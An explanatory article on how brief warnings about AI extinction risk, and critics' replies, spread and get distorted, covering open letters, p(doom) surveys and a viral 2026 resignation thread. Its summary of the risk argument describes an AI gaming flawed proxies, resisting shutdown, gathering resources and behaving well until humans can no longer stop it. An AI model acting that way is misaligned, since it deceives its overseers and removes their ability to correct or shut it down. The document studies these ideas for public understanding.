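# Short public messages about AI extinction risk: how they spread and how critics answer them

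## What the warnings and the counter-claims say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or some other permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers had written books and papers about it for years before it became a common subject of conversation in the spring of 2023, when it reached newspapers and social media through short messages. These sentences, slogans, headlines and posts stated a conclusion about the risk without the argument for it. Critics replied just as briefly that the warnings were advertising, helped big firms, came from a paid campaign, or drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The argument for the risk is in books, reports and long essays that set out its premises and uncertainties.

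### The argument in six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid the argument out premise by premise, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later put his premises into plainer terms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote for a wide audience and added more about competition between firms and between states. Put together, the chain runs roughly like this:

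1. AI systems come to outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
2. The goals of some of these systems differ from the ones their makers intended. Getting the two to match is the problem of alignment.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals resists correction and gathers resources.
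4. Companies and states deploy such systems anyway, because each fears that its rivals will get ahead.
5. The power these systems take adds up until all of humanity has lost control for good.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, either because people die out or because they survive with no real say over their future.

Steps 2 and 3 need the most explaining. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its goals line by line. They reward behaviour that scores well on some measure of what they want, and that measure is usually slightly inaccurate. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "proxy gaming" for a system that pursues such a flawed measure to an extreme. In this argument, a system could resist people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and more computers, and a system that has been switched off cannot reach any goal. A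 system that plans well would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and perhaps to behave as they want until they no longer can.

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, while warning that these were subjective numbers attached to imprecise claims. If the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole chain is all those probabilities multiplied together. Six steps at 80% each give about 26%, while six at 50% each give under 2%. Two people can therefore both think every step at least as likely as not and still differ more than tenfold on the conclusion, which explains a good deal of the later disagreement. Shapira's *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* presents the chain as a train ride with eleven stops, each a reason for getting off before the end. They include "AGI isn't coming soon" and "AI won't be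 a physical threat". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. In 2026, Shapira's debate programme took an audience of forecasters and AI researchers through the stops.

People use "AI risk" to mean more than power-seeking machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also cover people who deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance by engineering a pandemic, and accidents inside careless organisations. Carlsmith's argument does not cover these.

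### Four short warnings

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It calls on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs do not pause quickly. Its other demands include new regulators, auditing, watermarks and liability for harm. The letter is about two pages long and covers propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, but it does not use the word "extinction".

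The letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later. By 5 May it had 27,565. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed it, but few people at the leading labs did. The organisers conceded in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that not all the signatories fully agreed with them, and that somebody had maliciously added names to the list before the launch.

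The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. The full statement is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other dangers that threaten whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. As DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble is more than twice as long. The organisers explained in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

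*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people initially signed the statement, including the chief executives of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The third, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. Other signatories included Bill Gates, a US congressman, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact.

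The bluntest of the four is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither the title nor the subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, contains a "might" or "could". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to AI risk, and Nate Soares is its president. The 272-page book, published on 16 September 2025, describes the risk in detail. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) identifies its core view as that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default. The bluntness was deliberate. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between people who think cautious wording preserves access to government and universities, and the institute, which thinks the public is tired of hedged language and might respond to a plain case. A reviewer in Lawfare found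 the thesis unproven, partly because it depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which is unsettled.

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developing it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Extinction comes up only in the introductory paragraph above the statement, last in a list of concerns that starts with human economic obsolescence.

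According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the organisers' launch release, Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The release names no head of a leading AI company. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. Although the text is short, its meaning was disputed. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), called it a ban.

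### What the 22 words leave open

In its one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The words "the risk of extinction" presuppose that the risk exists.

The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no probability, so a signatory could put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or nine in ten and still think the risk deserves priority. It names no mechanism either, so it covers both a superintelligence that escapes control and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. It also gives no date and proposes no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the Center deliberately left out remedies because a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general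 concern but disagreed about the nature of the danger or what to do about it.

The 22-word statement drew signatures from people with very different views of the risk. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the earlier pause letter, as Worley (2023) notes in *Statement on AI Risk*, and thought it did not go far enough. He could sign the statement because it sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AGI to kill everyone by default. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after the statement's release, that he had signed it but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read it as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons,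 a "really low bar", and the headlines surprised him. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

The list of names is good evidence that the heads of the leading labs were willing to sign a public statement about extinction, but poor evidence of how likely any signatory thought extinction was. The organisers overstated the sentence the same day by heading their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence listed the two risks together as priorities, but the headline equates their size. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter and its 2025 statement also proposed remedies, and they got far less support from the people who run the labs.

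### Four short replies

The counter-claims took shape within weeks of the pause letter. Each fits in a sentence.

- The warnings are marketing, because a firm that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, made this argument early in 2023, writing that doomsaying was everywhere because OpenAI wanted it that way.
- The warnings serve regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to suit the firms it is supposed to restrain. An early version came from Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the 22 words. They wrote that the industry leaders who signed had proposed rules that "would further cement their power".
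- The alarm is an organised campaign that a few rich backers pay for. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* of April 2023, wrote of "AI panic as a business" and reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute €3.5 million of its €4 million budget for 2021. Later critics went further and alleged astroturfing, paid or coordinated promotion dressed up as spontaneous public opinion.
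- The warnings distract from present harms. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) answered the pause letter this way, and repeated the answer on the day of the 22 words.

The charge that the warnings were marketing reached ordinary news fastest. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (30 May 2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, DAIR's Dylan Baker combined this charge with that of distraction, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and arguing that it drew the public and regulators away from biased algorithms, exploited labour and stolen data. Yet the pause letter's first footnote had cited a paper co-written by DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, alongside Carlsmith's.

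The marketing, capture and campaign replies claim that the speakers have an unstated purpose. The distraction reply could be true even if every signatory were sincere. Schneier, who had signed, agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that more urgent harms deserved more weight. None of the four replies contradicts any of the six steps of the argument. A company can profit from a correct warning, so proving a motive does not refute the argument.

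### P(doom), doomers and accelerationists

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term to a programmer in Boston in 2009 and credits Yudkowsky with making it popular. By September 2026 it was "suddenly mainstream", as the economics columnist Tim Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to L'Express, the loudest intervention that month was a similar estimate from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee.

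The estimates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compared two forecasting studies, one of which used "superforecasters", people with better than average prediction records. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reproduced a December 2024 survey of researchers. Harford reported on a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, debated the commentator Prakash Narayanan, whose estimate is "literally zero".

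| Whose estimate | Event | By when | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine expert forecasters (2023) | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | AI causes human extinction | End of the century | 0.38% |
| Surveyed researchers (December 2024) | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated | Middle estimate 10%; half of answers between 1% and 25% |
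| AI forecasters (2026) | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Prakash Narayanan (2026) | "Doom" | 2050 | 0% |

Hinton himself has called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They accept that forecasting works well elsewhere. Their objection to the precision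 of these figures seems right, but it applies equally to 0% and 30.5%.

"Doomer" is the usual label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, and it is mostly an insult. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt defined doomers partly as people who invent scenarios without evidence, watch too much science fiction, and ask frightened people for money. Hendrycks also used the word when he complained to Roose about the misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". "Accelerationist" is the matching label for people who want AI built faster. It comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a tag that supporters put in their social media profiles.

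Labels such as "doomer" and "e/acc" combine a belief about the odds of extinction with a position on what to do, and many people fit neither. Prakash Narayanan used to have e/acc in his profile but decided the movement was not for him. He expects AI to start improving itself within a year and gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one, which he does not count as doom. Altman signed the extinction statement while running OpenAI, which made GPT-4. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official who signed the 2025 statement, objected to casting the debate as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

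## What is lost when the argument is shortened

Fidelity is how much of an idea's content survives when people pass it on. A slogan about extinction contains far less than Carlsmith's six premises, but it can still be a fair summary, depending on what changed. Omission drops a qualifier, as when "extinction or severe disempowerment" becomes "extinction". Substitution replaces the original claim with a similar one, as when "few researchers call this their biggest worry" becomes "few researchers worry about this". Reversal leaves the audience believing the opposite of what the source meant, as happened to Schneier when newspapers presented everyone who signed the 22-word statement as warning of extinction.

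### Two accounts of why ideas get simpler

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism once put much of its effort into press coverage but later grew wary of it. Kerry Vaughan explained why in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), comparing the problem to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled.

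Vaughan judged a channel on how many ideas it has room for, how much nuance each idea gets, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether speakers can adjust the message in response to how people take it. A heated argument on Twitter does badly on all four, and a long private conversation does well. Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Its advocates had written a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis about it, but one headline shortened it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan thought coverage like this could shrink the movement in the long run, because people who would have liked the full idea might reject the crude one for good. This prediction assumes that many people would like the full idea. The Centre turned to books, podcasts and meetings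 in person.

Raymond Arnold's *You Have About Five Words* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more people you need to reach, the less you can communicate to all of them. With one colleague, you can talk for as long as it takes. A hundred people will not all read the same books, so Arnold estimated that they would have several blog posts in common. A thousand people would share one post at most, and for thousands, "You have about five words." Arnold warned that the numbers were "made up and/or sketchily sourced". A LessWrong reviewer, in *You get about how many words exactly*, thought the post had a true and important core but Arnold had not justified the main claim.

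Arnold was writing after many people had misread the slogan that effective altruism was "talent constrained" as a message about their own prospects. Some readers concluded that movements should pick simpler slogans, but Arnold's advice was closer to "scale up more carefully". Neither Arnold nor Vaughan measured anything, but other researchers have.

### Chains of ten people

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran a controlled version of the whispering game with information about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. In each of 15 chains of up to ten people, the first participant read six media articles about triclosan, for three minutes each, and then discussed it with a second person who had read none of them. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The conversations had no time limit.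 The researchers transcribed them and tracked 61 units of information from one conversation to the next.

Most of the information was lost quickly. In the chain the researchers describe in detail, the first conversation contained 30 units of information. Thirteen of these came up in the second conversation, and three survived to the last, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new units, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of what one chain mentioned at the start was missing from another, rising to 87% by the tenth position. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding.

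Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, about a quarter of the negative statements were left by the tenth position, compared with about a ninth of the positive ones. Listeners also moved towards the tone of what they heard, closing nearly half the gap between it and their earlier view. People who thought triclosan was dangerous were somewhat more likely to leave out the reassuring parts when they passed the message on. So most of the facts were lost, but people still passed on a judgement of how dangerous triclosan was.

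The drift towards alarm may come partly from the participants, who were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics before the experiment, averaging about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the researchers' computer simulations, a message passed around a like-minded group moved towards what the group already believed, even if it had first supported the opposite view, so a group of sceptics would turn a warning into reassurance.

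The participants were speaking from memory, whereas people online can copy a sentence exactly, so reposting the 22-word statement keeps every word. Distortion online is more likely when somebody paraphrases, writes a headline or moves a number from one document to another.

### One survey, several numbers

The most quoted number about expert opinion comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of those they reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. They asked each person one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

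| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the second row, the median for losing control of AI is twice the median for catastrophe from AI advances in general. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all of them together. The wording of the questions seems to have caused this, and Grace and colleagues warn about such effects. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers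 asked.

Some of those invited to take the survey objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI scholarly association, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat, and he declined to take part. Another complaint was that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that about 95% of respondents had answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction.

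The survey result then lost detail as others repeated it. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* kept the median but dropped "disempowerment". The survey did not ask about extinction separately, so nobody can say how much of the 5% extinction alone accounts for. The journalists had some excuse, since Grace and colleagues headed their own section "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, gives "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". This phrase leaves out both disempowerment and the 5% median, and the references for it include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The review later says that definitions of "doom" vary.

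The figure changed most in a press release from Stop AI, a protest group that was about to blockade OpenAI's entrance in October 2024. According to the release, AI experts had said in polls that building AGI carries a "14-30% chance of causing human extinction". One of the group's organisers said the 14% was the mean from the AI Impacts survey. The 30% was a median from Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Bensinger had written to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. The questions were about existential risk, which covers more than extinction, and Bensinger advised against drawing strong conclusions because people's views might have affected whether they replied.

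The bottom of the range was a mean and the top was a median. Using medians for both would have given a range of 5% to 30%. The release also called people who had made AI risk their career "AI experts" and changed "existential risk" to "extinction". The organiser conceded that combining the two numbers made no sense, but defended the release's other figure, a probability of extinction above 99%. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that nobody would notice anything else in the release, and that people who checked what experts think would dismiss the group as cranks.

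A short summary can be accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarizes a survey in two sentences that give the question, the median, the mean and the number of answers. Its authors asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question, and the average answer was 50.5%. They list reasons for the gap between the two results, starting with the audience having chosen to attend because the subject interested them.

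Individual estimates are just as easy to distort. Dario Amodei gave a "25 percent chance that things go really really badly", as quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. That could include outcomes well short of extinction, so the 25% does not belong in a list of extinction estimates. The safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die if this happens. Quoting only "most people could die" would reproduce his words exactly but omit both conditions.

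### The 3% and the newer surveys

The best-known figure on the other side is 3%. On 21 April 2026, *Nature* reported that only about that share of AI researchers had named existential risk as their main worry. The figure came from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and asked, among other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, and existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

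No worry got a large share. The most common, malicious use, had 10.6%, while bias had 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. The 3.4% for existential risk no more proves that researchers dismiss extinction than the 4.5% for bias proves that they dismiss biased algorithms. Two related fears, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), were separate categories. Adding them to existential risk gives 8.4% at most, close to misinformation at 8.8%, though merging the various kinds of misuse gives nearly 25%. It is fair to conclude that in mid-2024 most researchers were thinking mainly about other things.

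The shortened versions went further. Ananya Karanam, one of the survey's authors, wrote an article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. In the text, Karanam is more careful, writing that 3% were "most worried" and that this figure "doesn't tell the full story". Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) drops "most" from its title. Both headlines treat researchers who did not rank this worry first as not having it. The survey answers were also nearly two years old when Nature reported them.

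The 3% is compatible with the 5% from Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can think that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the earlier survey because they think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The two teams have also disagreed about the London survey's response rate. The paper gives 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts gives 4%, which matches the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed.

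Few newer surveys use the same question. The closest in wording is the December 2024 survey that Hanania reproduced, which had a median of 10%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on several rounds of questions to 272 experts, in which a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people alive. Shortening this to "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would invite readers to imagine something thousands of times worse.

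Two small polls came out in autumn 2026. In one, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, led with the finding that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently writing about the same poll, led with the finding that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both can be true, since the second figure also includes those who wanted to stop development. In the other poll, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported.

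| Survey | When asked | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries you most | Existential risk: 3.4% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, for 24 separate risks | Over 10% for 18 of them |
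| Cybernews, via Playtech | October 2026 | Is self-improving AI a plausible major risk to humanity within five years? | Very: 30.4%; somewhat: 33.3%; not at all: 7.8% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, via Omni | Autumn 2026 | Probability of extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

### Critics shorten their claims too

The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The short version, that the warnings are a ploy or a stunt, replaces this claim about effects with one about intentions, which needs different evidence.

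The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* has the same gap between headline and text. The headline also calls the warnings a "fear campaign", which suggests somebody organised them. The article argues more modestly that with money and power at stake, "fearmongering presents an opportunity". The first half of the headline is also a reply to a stronger claim than most of the warners had made. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% agrees that AI probably won't kill us all, and anyone who signed the 22-word statement could agree too. The headline does contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, but their book came out two years later.

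Critics of p(doom) figures also make mistakes with them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes much the same objection to the figures as Narayanan and Kapoor. She quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly, but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". This shortens the window to about four years and makes his estimate much more alarming.

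### The argument over being brief

The case for short messages is that people have limited attention, and even a careful report that gives the full argument has no effect if nobody opens it. Leaving out the argument also does not make a conclusion false. Few people would call "Smoking kills" misleading, though it leaves out the dose, the mechanism and the many smokers who die of something else.

Whether a missing detail matters depends on the decision. A government choosing whether to spend money on reducing the risk would probably do the same at 2% as at 17%, so an imprecise number in that range does little harm. But the difference could change its decision on whether to ban superintelligence, because it would have to weigh the risk against what it would give up.

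Advocates who oppose mass outreach have two main worries. The first, raised by Vaughan, is that a crude first impression is hard to undo. The reply to Stop AI shows how one inflated figure can discredit everything printed beside it. The second is that the public interprets even an accurate number differently from people in the field. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety mentioned a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. But the comparison also supports telling the public, since the passengers would be right to want to know.

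Not everyone in effective altruism accepted the Centre's caution. In *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a campaigner with more than six years of social media experience criticised how the movement was using the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute departed further from that caution by putting its bluntest conclusion on the cover of a book.

Vaughan's advice made more sense in 2017 than it does now. It depended on a movement being able to decide whether the public heard about its ideas, and nobody has had that choice with AI extinction since 2023. Advocates can still choose which short version to repeat, and an accurate one can be short. "Most researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" is 19 words, three fewer than the Center for AI Safety's statement.

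## How the messages travel, and how far detailed accounts get

Even an accurate warning about AI does no good unless people see it, and most reach few people. The biggest exception so far is a set of seven posts that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, published on X (formerly Twitter) on the evening of 8 September 2026. More senior people had been saying much the same in public for years, so the case is useful for studying why some short messages spread and others don't.

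### Seven posts from a park bench

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns its basic abilities from enormous amounts of data. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he posted from a bench in Alamo Square, a San Francisco park. In his opening post, reproduced in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

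The sentence that made the headlines came further down, where he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the lines around it, in which Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private. His claim about what AI developers believe is easier to check than a claim about the future.

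Coxon then explained why people who believe this carry on. Dalmacija Danas published his posts in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had, he said, but the company was stuck in a race, didn't expect anyone else to act responsibly, and concluded that it had to do the job itself. He called this an "arrogant gamble" that "shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat software). Of the six steps in the argument for existential risk, he covered growing capability and the race between firms, but wrote almost nothing about why an AI system would have the wrong goals or resist correction.

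Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon did not answer the essential question of what people are supposed to do. Coxon did touch on it in a couple of sentences near the end of the thread. He was optimistic about cooperation, and thought that alarming incidents had made it easier for American labs to agree on a common pace. He also wrote that preventing a global race might take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini is right that this is not much of a plan.

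### The first day

*Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, a profile in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, reports that Coxon wrote the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend, and asked about ten people to share it. He told CNN that he had wanted the story to go slightly viral but had not expected anything on this scale. He had also given the story to The Wall Street Journal, which published it at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before the posts appeared.

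Those times come from amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter hostile to the episode. According to the newsletter, three people reposted the thread with comments within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that helped shape California's AI legislation, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Kleine Zeitung, which is not hostile to Coxon, also reports that Kokotajlo shared the thread with his 50,000 followers after ten minutes. Some critics, including Goertzel (2026) in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, saw the episode as a practised media operation.

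Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied at 9:27 p.m. that "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. By the end of Wednesday his post had 30 million views, according to Protos' *Anthropic’s AI doomsayer worked at Ripple*.

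Other employees followed. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* quotes an internal Anthropic chat, reported on by The New York Times, in which one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and another answered that this was a good thing.

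Coxon's post got nearly nine-tenths of its views in the first 45 hours. It passed 115 million on Wednesday, when he spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and 150 million by Thursday afternoon, when Forlini wrote about it. It had 169 million on Sunday, by paddo's count, and Kleine Zeitung later gave 171 million. The newspaper's first-day figure of over 90 million is lower than the others because it is only a minimum.

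The story moved from X to interviews with CBS News, CNN, Wired, Time and Axios. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday. He had joined X only in January, followed 22 accounts and now had almost 300,000 followers.

### What a view counts

X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post in a feed, in search results or on a profile, even if they don't click on it or read to the end. The same person can count twice, for instance by seeing the post on a laptop and later on a phone, and authors' views of their own posts also count. X counts views of each post in a thread separately, so the figure for the opening post does not show how many people reached the later ones.

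News reports counted these views as people. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Kleine Zeitung wrote that 171 million people had read the message. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* cites a figure from the data firm Similarweb that makes this hard to believe: X had 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026. The newsletter amuse on X reported 123 million views in the first 24 hours. If each had come from a different mobile user, nearly everyone who opens the app on a normal day would have seen Coxon's post. Computer users and occasional visitors enlarge the pool, so this is not impossible, but a good part of the views probably came from people who saw the post several times.

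The counting rule is equally generous to every post, so ratios between posts are more trustworthy than the totals.

### Warnings that went less far

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, posted a similar thread when he resigned in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since it began, published his resignation letter on X in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their reach with Coxon's.

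| Author | Date | Position | What he wrote | Views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Left OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Left Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Left Anthropic | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | 171 million |
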